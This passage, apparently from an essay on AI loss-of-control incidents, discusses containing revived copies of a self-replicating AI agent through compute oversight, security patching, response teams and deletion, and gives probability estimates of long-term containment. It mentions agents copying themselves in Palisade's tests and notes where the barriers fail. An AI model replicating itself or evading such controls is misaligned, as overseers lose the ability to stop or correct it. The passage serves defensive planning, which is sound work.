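If investigators can't remove every copy, they can try to make the remaining ones hard to revive and to stop any revival quickly. In epidemiology, this would be called control rather than eradication. The rinderpest programme similarly keeps vaccine reserves in case the disease returns. Three approved facilities hold, or can produce, about 2.5 million doses in total, according to Budke and colleagues. Officials decided to maintain and expand the reserves after researchers found that vaccinating cattle against a related virus that infects sheep and goats did not protect them from rinderpest.

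For the largest models, the most useful barrier is oversight of computing power. Just holding 2.5 TB of weights in memory takes 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 GB each. Most people would have to rent that much equipment, so the rental company could check the customer's identity and look for suspicious use. Governments could also track sales of advanced chips, much as they monitor materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. These measures would do little to stop a model that runs on a single GPU, and they will become less effective against larger models as hardware gets cheaper.

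Fixing known security flaws and replacing stolen passwords would limit what a revived agent could do. However, these measures cannot stop someone from restarting a copy on their own computer, and a capable agent may find a weakness that defenders have missed.

Some revivals will get past these barriers, so response teams also need to be ready to disconnect machines, revoke credentials and begin another cleanup. An agent that copied itself as quickly as those in Palisade's tests could leave more dormant copies within a day than there were before. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) addresses preparation for such emergencies. Vermeer also recommends agreeing plans with other countries in advance, because a crisis would leave no time to negotiate them from scratch.

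Critics can reasonably object that this approach has to succeed against every revival indefinitely. Suppose someone revives a copy once a year and responders have a 99% chance of containing it before it causes a disaster. Their chance of containing every revival for 50 years is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%. With five revivals a year, it falls to 8%. If the chance of failure never falls, a disaster eventually becomes almost certain.

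The long-term outlook is better if defences keep improving. Suppose there is one revival a year, and the chance that responders fail starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year. They would then have about a 90% chance of never failing, however long the copies last. Such steady progress isn't guaranteed, because cheaper hardware and better tools would also help whoever revives the model. But a failure need not be permanent if responders can regain control before the damage becomes irreversible.

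Deleting some copies can help even when deleting all of them is impossible. If each copy has a 1% chance of being revived in a given year, 100 copies lead to an average of one revival a year, while ten lead to one a decade. If responders contain 99% of revivals, deleting 90 of the 100 copies raises the chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster from about 61% to 95%. The benefit is much smaller if a determined person already knows where one of the remaining ten is.
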